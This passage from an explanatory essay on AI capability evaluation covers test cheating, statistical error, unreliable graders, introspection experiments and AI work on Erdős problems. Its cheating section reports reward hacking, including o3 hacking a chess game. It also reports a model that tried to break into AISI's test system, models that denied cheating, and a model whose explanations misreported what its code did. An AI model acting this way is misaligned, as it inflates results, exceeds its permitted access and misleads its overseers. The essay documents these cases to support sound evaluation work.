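The newer model, Mythos Preview, cheated less on all four. Telling a model not to cheat usually helped, but Opus 4.6 cheated more on the interface tasks after the warning.

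A task can also be possible in principle but far beyond the model. The research group Palisade told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than they were. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. o3 would have seemed superb at chess to anyone who looked only at the results.

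Rates like these can give a rough correction for an ordinary test. Suppose that a model solves a share *a* of the tasks honestly and cheats its way through a share *c* of the rest. Its score is then

score = a + (1 − a) × c

If the score is 72% and the model passes 30% of impossible versions of the tasks, then *a*, the share of tasks it can solve honestly, is 60%. If it passes only 5% of the impossible versions, *a* is about 71%. This estimate assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks that are too hard for it as on impossible ones. It may well cheat more on the impossible ones, after running out of honest things to try, and then the correction is too large.

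Impossible tasks can also be risky. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set up a hacking task incorrectly, so that no model could solve it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that a model attempting the task ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test system, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed because AISI had secured the system well.

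Working in teams makes cheating more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents who were told that any work passing the visible tests would count and who couldn't see teammates' work, 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat succeed. A tester who lets agents share their work therefore can't treat their passes as independent evidence.

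### Reading the transcripts

The transcript of a run often shows how an agent got its answer, which a passing score does not. It is the full log, including the instructions, the model's comments and the actions it took. A long test produces far too much text for people to read, so testers usually have another model search it for signs of cheating, then check the results themselves.

Checking for cheating works fairly well when the cheating is blatant. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared three ways of catching it: extra hidden tests, a search for edited test files, and a model acting as judge. The judge was very effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

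Asking the model whether it cheated works much less well. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI examined five leading models on hacking tasks. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI says it reads transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and knows of no successful cheating in those results, but accepts that it may have missed some.

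A reviewer also has to compare what the model wrote about its work with the work itself. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, November 2026) describes a case in which an automatic grader accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's explanations sounded honest, and peralice at first thought the accusation was wrong. But the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the model's code, and the difference mattered.

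Testers can estimate how much cheating the search misses by reading a random sample of the runs it did not flag. If they find none in 100 of these runs, the share of unflagged runs with cheating is probably below 3%. They should then close off any shortcuts they have found and rerun the affected tasks, as Anthropic did, because counting every affected task as a failure may understate what the model can do. Testers can also use transcripts to correct scores that are too low. CAISI points out that transcripts reveal broken tools and faulty tasks as well as cheating.

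### Cheating rates in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work and counted how often they cheated. Faisal's report supplies the figures for several models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
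| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too big to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. That is bad behaviour, but it wouldn't necessarily make a model look more capable than it is.

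The rates also depend heavily on the test. On a benchmark that peralice is helping to develop, which tempts agents with obvious shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. When peralice added a line to one scenario telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. This result comes from a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a low cheating rate on a test that the model can recognise may be a poor guide to how often it cheats when it can't tell that it is being tested.

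## Could the result be chance or the best of many attempts?

Even on a sound test without cheating, a model can score higher than its ability warrants. It may have been lucky with the questions, or somebody may have run it many times and reported the best run. Testers can calculate how much luck is likely to affect a score.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on the whole set. For questions that are either right or wrong, it is

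standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. A score of 30% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 21% to 39%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 that the simple formula gives. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as precise a score as 1,000 unrelated ones would.

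Comparing two models on the same questions has the opposite effect. Suppose an older model solves 30 of 100 questions and a newer one solves 40. If testers treat these as separate scores, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be luck. Now suppose both models solve the same 23 questions, the newer one alone solves another 17, and the older one alone solves another 7. Comparing them question by question cuts the standard error to 4.8 points, because it removes the luck of getting an easy or a hard set. The gap is then just above the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously, which is about twice the standard error.

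### Running the same test again

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, using a starting number called the random seed, so its score changes from run to run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests, then varied other conditions that papers often leave out. The effects were largest on small contests such as AIME 2024, where one more correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 percentage points.

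| What changed | Largest reported difference in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Sampling temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits how unlikely a token the model may pick | 8 points |
| Computer hardware | 8 points |
| Testing software | 4.5 points |

Hardware can affect results because different chips round numbers slightly differently. A tiny difference can change one token, which then changes the rest of the answer. Prompt format also mattered. Models trained to follow instructions did worse without their usual chat format, but a base model can do better without it, as Qwen2.5-Math did.

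Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. This reduces the effect of chance differences between runs, but not the effect of which questions the test happens to contain. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, having the model answer each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

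Training also involves chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a model that reasons in Greek, identical except for the random seed. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider spread than any change to the data or training method produced in the study. The weakest model left out the required answer line 41% of the time, so part of its low score came from formatting. Someone who trained only one model with each of two methods could have mistaken this spread for a real difference between the methods.

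### Gains that survived a second look

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME contest. They used the 2025 contest as a check with newer questions.

| Model | Further training | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% → 29.7% | 22.3% → 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% |
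| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| OpenThinker | Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but almost none of that improvement held up. DeepScaleR's gains did hold up, as did most of the gains from training models to imitate a stronger one. LIMR gained 10 points on the older contest but none on the newer one, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to familiar tests.

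They criticize FastCuRL more harshly, saying its gain did not carry over significantly to 2025. But its 4.7-point gain there is more than twice the error that run-to-run variation would produce in an average of ten runs. The gain could still be luck, because there are only 30 questions, but the result doesn't show that it was.

### Looking for many abilities at once

Suppose testers run 40 independent probes for dangerous abilities on a model that has none of them, and each probe has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Anyone who hears only about the probe that gave a false alarm will think the chance of one was 1%.

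The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each of the 40 probes would need a threshold of 0.125%. That makes real abilities easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that testers flag, which suits a first search.

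Any correction needs the true number of tests, including abandoned ones. Outsiders rarely know this number, and AI's failures on open mathematical problems often go unreported. Testers can help by writing down the tests, the scoring rule and the planned number of runs before they start.

Testers can also repeat a surprising test with fresh questions. If a result counted only when it appeared both times, the chance of any false alarm across the 40 probes would fall to about 0.4%. Repeating a test guards only against chance, because a flaw in the test would produce the same false alarm again.

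Repeating the test with new questions also corrects the overestimate that comes from selecting the highest score. If ten equally good models whose true score is 30% each take a different 100-question test, the best of them will score about 37% on average. On new questions, that model's score should fall back towards 30%.

### One success in a hundred

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The model can solve the problem, but it fails on almost every attempt.

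Pass@k makes the number of attempts explicit, so this model's pass@100 on the problem is 63%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making *n* attempts at each problem, counting the *c* correct ones, and averaging this quantity over the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct attempt. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ instead gives too low an answer on average. For a true success rate of 1%, with 200 attempts and *k* = 100, that formula gives about 55% on average, but the right answer is 63%.

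Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. A version of OpenAI's early programming model Codex solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to pick the best of 100 attempts. When they instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so a user without the tests would have got less than a fifth of the gain. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same difficulty with models trained to rate answers and with majority voting, where a correct answer that appears in only 1% of attempts is easily outvoted.

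### Checkers that make mistakes

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers can ruin the search for a rare success. As *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out, the share of accepted answers that are right is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

where *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, *T* the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If 1% of attempts are right and the checker accepts all of those, the results are:

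| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

More attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this on two programming benchmarks. They took programs that had passed the ordinary tests and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests but fail the hidden ones. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

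Checking each answer several times helps only if the checker's mistakes are independent. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 40% of attempts are right, and 60% of the wrong answers are convincing enough that the checker accepts them three times out of four. With a single check, 56% of the accepted answers are right. Taking a majority vote over more and more checks lowers that to 50%, because the convincing wrong answers then pass the vote every time.

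### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, June 2023) reported that GPT-4 had correctly answered all 288 questions in a test drawn from courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The result combined repeated attempts with a weak checker, GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 passed 90% of its own answers to a plain prompt. The researchers then tried the remaining questions with other prompts, such as one with worked examples and one that asked GPT-4 to criticise its own answer, until every question had a passing answer. The score rose to 93%, 95%, 97% and finally 100%.

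A careless grader could produce most of that rise even if none of the new answers were correct. If it wrongly accepted three in ten of the new answers in each round, the score would go from 90% to the reported 93%, 95% and 97%. The grader may not have made these errors, but the rising scores are no evidence that the better prompts helped.

Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, examined the data within days. They found ten questions that nobody could have solved from the information given, so a perfect score was a sign of error. According to Wccftech (2023), the program also used the recorded correct answers to decide when to switch prompts, which nobody could do without already knowing the answers. iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023) reports that some of the worked examples nearly gave the answers away.

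The students then reran the plain prompt and, with help from outside experts, graded 96 answers. About 58% were correct, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. The grading was unfinished, but the standard error is only about five points, so chance can't explain the gap between 58% and the reported 90%.

The paper's authors withdrew it on 24 June, saying they had not received permission to release the data. Three of them, all MIT professors, said in a statement that "no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree". Later models can largely do what the paper claimed GPT-4 could. In August 2026, a committee at MIT (2026) reported that AI could produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum. A credible solution may not be correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the debunking that AI was far from this ability.

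### How often graders are wrong

AI graders have improved since GPT-4, but some still pass many bad answers. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs written by AI, and compared their grades with those of seven AI judges. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. It must therefore have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient, but still inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

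AI graders can also be too strict. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared grades for students' proofs. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, but agreed with the AI only 67% and 63% of the time. The AI often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did. Disagreements between the two humans often arose because one had missed an error. Human graders may not realise they have missed something. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain.

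A grader's errors can cancel out in an average. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, an AI judge gave GPT-5 82% and human experts gave it 81%, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, even among the experts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a correlation of at least 0.93 between its automatic grader and human experts on models' average grades, but recommends human checks of individual results. A surprising success is often a single answer, so a grader that is accurate on average may not help much in checking it.

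Testers who know a grader's error rates can correct an average score:

true score = (reported score − F) / (T − F)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With that judge, a model that got everything wrong would score 30%, and a reported score of 36% would mean a true score of 10%. This correction requires error rates that are accurate for the model being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, because even a small remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead in a close contest.

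The correction is nearly useless when successes are rare. With the same judge, a model that was right 1% of the time would score 30.6%, while one that was never right would score 30%. To tell the two apart, testers would need to know the false-accept rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, which would take more than 20,000 answers already known to be wrong.

Examining the accepted answers takes much less work. If 1% of attempts are right and a checker wrongly accepts 5% of the others, 100 attempts will produce, on average, about six accepted answers, one of which is right. Two experts can judge all six independently, then discuss any they disagree on.

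## How can one test for an ability that could be imitated from text?

A language model asked how it solved a sum may reply that it added the tens first and then felt unsure about the carry. People often write sentences like this, so the model could produce one without examining its own workings. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) points out that training text contains many examples of people reflecting on their thoughts. It also contains many stories about what one person thinks another knows.

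Testers need questions that can be answered fluently but wrongly, and they need to know the right answers themselves. A good imitator would also produce fluent, original answers. Searching the training data or altering the questions is little help, because the training data contains examples of the whole behaviour.

### Planting a thought

Introspection is the ability to observe and report one's own internal states. Testers usually don't know what those states are, so they can't check whether a report is accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by creating the state deliberately. The study first appeared in October 2025 in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

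As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when the prompt asked it to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept. Adding it at one layer pushes the model towards that concept:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept

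The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and that some trials were controls with no injection. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A second model marked the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, name the right concept, and claim a detection before mentioning the concept.

The order matters because the injection itself makes the model more likely to say "bread". If that alone leads the model to complete "I am thinking about" with "bread", it has named the right concept without noticing anything. Once the word is in the reply, the model can also read it, see that it doesn't fit and infer that something odd has happened. In one trial, a model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then changed its answer. When the model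 first has to say yes or no, the text is the same in injection and control trials, so it can distinguish them only through its activations.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials. The publicly released versions of Claude made no false claims of detection in 100 control trials, which puts their false-alarm rate below about 3%. A "yes" is therefore good evidence of an injection, but the models missed most injections, so a "no" is very weak evidence that there wasn't one. The 20% figure may be slightly too high, because it comes from 50 words at the best layer and strength that Lindsey tried.

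Lindsey checked whether injections simply make a model say yes, and found that the same injections did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model might also have claimed a detection just to get a chance to talk about the concept, so Lindsey told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. But the results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

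In another experiment, which did not mention injected thoughts, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as though Opus 4.1 had written it, and the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before that word, the model said it had meant to write the word. The conversation was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations.

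None of this confirms the rest of what the models wrote. Opus 4.1 described one injection as "a gentle intrusion or a whisper", and Lindsey warns that the model may have made up such details.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude, but they have repeated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports tests with 821 concepts on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer and Llama detected 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 controls for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could still be several per cent.

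The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Instead, they seem to detect that something is odd and then guess an ordinary word.

A negative control works best when it closely resembles the real test. Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions that resembled the real one but had an obvious answer of no, and found a bias that Lindsey's unrelated questions could have missed. At one of the better settings, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as into itself. At the layers the researchers trusted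 most, it detected its own injections at a higher rate than any of these, so the effect is real, but 53.9% overstates it.

Lindsey told Transformer, in *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, that the ability to detect injected thoughts "emerged without training". Nobody trained the models for this task, but another kind of training seems necessary. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested the open model Gemma 3 27B after pretraining alone. The model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and in about 40% of trials with moderate injections. This is what imitation looks like, because the model had learned to talk about injected thoughts but its answers did not depend on whether one was present.

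In OLMo 3.1, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, the ability appeared only after the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. False alarms fell to almost zero, while some true detections remained. Training the model only to imitate good answers did not have this effect.

Much of the ability may also be hidden. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and the same researchers suspected that this training suppressed true reports. When they removed the internal signal that drives Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found traces of detection in the probabilities that Qwen-32B gave to possible answers, even though the researchers had stopped the injection before asking the question. A document with background information about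 introspection helped Qwen but lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence against this ability too.

### Tampering or just something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true in the same trials of Lindsey's experiment. To separate them, they added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported this as an injected thought. The researchers then asked the models to choose between "a manipulated prompt", "an injection" and "neither". Llama mostly chose "an injection" and Qwen mostly chose "neither", so the models could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

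This shows that the models' reports don't identify the cause of the disturbance. The models may still detect something about themselves, because a prompt about an obsession changes the activations too. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. But they point out that a simple alarm that goes off whenever activations become unusually large could pass Lindsey's test without any self-examination.

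Lindsey's results count against the crudest version of that alarm. Random lists of numbers, added at a size that matched a concept injected at four times the usual strength, produced a detection in only 9 of 100 trials. If only size mattered, they should have produced detections more often than the concepts did. A more complicated alarm is still possible, and distinguishing it from genuine self-monitoring would require studying the model's internal workings closely.

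Singh and colleagues have a stronger case against another kind of introspection test. Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations, then asked the model to predict the labels of new sentences from examples. The sentences described good and bad behaviour, and the labels largely followed that difference, so a reader could learn them from the text alone. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations instead, the model was barely more accurate than if it had always guessed the most common label.

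### Other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to keep track of what others think and know. In the classic test for children, a child hears a story in which one person puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another person moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. A child who understands that people can hold false beliefs picks the original place.

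In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could recognise when a person in a story has an outdated belief. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But new stories can share an old plot, so a model could pass by learning that the person in such stories always has the outdated belief.

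Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief stories so that the person no longer had a false belief. In one original story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version, the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 answered many of the original stories correctly but still attributed the false belief to people who could see the truth. Ullman concluded that the model probably had no theory of mind. However, the model might have understood beliefs but not that people can see through a transparent bag. Asking it whether the person could see the popcorn would have helped to separate these explanations.

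These are past failures of a model from 2022. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes Trott and colleagues' study of 41 open models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character could know. The statistics of language did not fully explain this sensitivity in people, so people may use something that models can't learn from text alone.

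Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how models solve these stories by altering the activity of particular components, mainly in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and observing how its answers changed. One group of components tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The model used much of the same mechanism for questions about outdated photographs, which involve no minds.

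That makes it unlikely that this model, at least, is only memorising story plots. Whether the result counts as a theory of mind depends on whether theory of mind requires a dedicated mechanism. A correct prediction of where someone will look for their keys is useful either way. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that models also do some processing specific to beliefs.

Newer tests move away from the familiar stories. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses problems in which players have to coordinate by reasoning about what they all know. *OmniToM* (2026) has models state each character's beliefs. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) scores models on what they do instead of what they say, and reports that they have particular trouble modelling their own mental states.

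A test in any format should include equal numbers of cases where the other person knows about the change and cases where they don't, in random order. A model that always gives the outdated answer will then score 50%, however well it explains its answers.

### Do models know what they can do?

If models could report their own abilities accurately, testers could ask them what to look for. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then gave them the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

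Experience helped only some of the models. In another experiment, models could accept or decline a series of paid tasks, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. After eight tasks, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they declined more tasks, not because they got better at choosing them. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models can repeat performance figures they are given but struggle to judge themselves from experience.

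On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident as they worked. The benchmark's flawed tests may partly explain this, since they can make a model that was rightly confident in its fix look overconfident.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found a similar pattern when it asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes a study in which people, as well as four language models, tended to overestimate how well they would do at trivia and other games.

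An overconfident model's prediction that it will succeed at a task is weak evidence that it can. If it predicts success on 90% of the tasks it can do and 80% of those it can't, that prediction is only about 1.1 times as likely on a task it can do as on one it can't. A prediction of failure is more informative, because it is twice as likely on a task the model can't do.

But a "no" can also depend on irrelevant details. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that, in about three-quarters of the pairs tried, Claude said it could draw a pleasant thing but not an unpleasant one. The wording of the prompt may have made the model unsure of its abilities.

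### Outdated descriptions of AI

Models may underrate their own abilities. They learn about AI from text written before their training cutoff, and that text describes earlier, weaker systems. A model that applies those descriptions to itself will expect to fail at things it can do.

The argument is right that models describe themselves largely in general terms. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would give in to pressure from a user. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text.

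But on questions of ability, models predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument. Together with the overconfidence on programming tasks, this suggests that outdated text doesn't make models underrate their chances overall. It could still lower their estimates while something else, such as training to sound helpful, raises them by more. The net effect may also change as models improve, since a model that solves 95% of tasks can overestimate its success rate by at most five percentage points.

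Speed supports the argument better. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5 typically overestimated how long it would take by a factor of about six, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks and found smaller errors, still mostly overestimates.

| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long |
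|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% |

Text about older AI systems is only one possible cause. Garikaparthi thinks models rely on what they have read about how long tasks take people. A model also has no direct way to sense its own speed, which depends partly on the computers that run it. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable 5 expected a skilled professional to take about four times as long as the model itself would, so the models do expect to be faster than people but may underestimate how much faster.

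None of these studies tests the argument directly. Researchers could do so by choosing two sets of tasks that a model solves equally often, one of them famous for defeating earlier AI systems, and asking the model to predict its success rate on each. If outdated text affects its predictions, it should predict a lower rate on the famous set.

Underrating can also lower performance. According to Fortune (2025), the software company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, so it took shortcuts. It stopped taking them when Cognition gave it a much larger token allowance but capped how much it could use.

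Other models' results are a better guide to which subjects a model will do well in than the model's own predictions. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a model's scores across subjects had a correlation of 0.83 with the average scores of other models, and 0.43 with the predictions it made after seeing the questions.

### Tying the answer to a hidden fact

To test an ability that text could imitate, testers should make the right answer depend on a fact the model could learn only by using that ability. Lindsey does this by choosing in each trial whether to inject a concept, so the model can't work out from anything it has read which trials include an injection.

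Testers also have to remove anything that would let a system find the answer without the ability being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had a record of its work full of timestamps when it was asked how long a finished task had taken, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other clues, the typical error grew to a factor of 5.4.

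Random choices made after pretraining are a good source of hidden facts. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately. No earlier text could have contained those numbers, so the reports were not imitation. However, the models may have stored facts about themselves during training without observing their decisions as they made them.

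As with the password-locked models, testers can check that such a test is sensitive enough by trying it on a model known to have the ability. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used a model trained to detect injections. The model passed easily, with a gap of about five standard deviations between its responses to real and sham injections.

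## What do AI proofs of open problems show about new ability?

In mathematics, the hidden fact can be the solution to an open problem, which no model can have read if nobody has written it down. Mathematicians can also check a proof without trusting its source. Mathematics is therefore the best-documented field in which AI systems have done things that their record gave little reason to expect, though some problems that seem open have already been solved.

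### Ten problems with published answers

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. Bloom replied that "open" on the list meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions, and Weil deleted the post.

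Searching decades of papers for a result that may be stated in different terms is hard, and GPT-5 had found answers that the list's human readers had missed. This was evidence of skill at searching the literature, but Weil had presented it as evidence that GPT-5 could prove theorems.

### Obscure problems and hard ones

In January 2026, models began to produce proofs of their own. GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 281, about covering the whole numbers with remainder classes. Readers then noticed that two much older theorems together already gave the answer. The model had taken a different route, so it had probably not copied a proof, but the problem had only looked open. The original wording of problem 728, about divisibility between factorials, allowed trivial answers, so people had to work out what Erdős meant before GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, could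 settle it.

The Fields medalist Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI's contributions to Erdős problems and prefaces it with warnings. The problems differ enormously in difficulty. A problem listed as open may already have been solved, unless someone has searched the literature thoroughly. People rarely report failed attempts, and a mistake in a problem's wording can let a solver answer it on a technicality.

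Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems shows how much these warnings matter. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They settled 13, five with solutions that seemed to be new and eight that already had solutions in the literature. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

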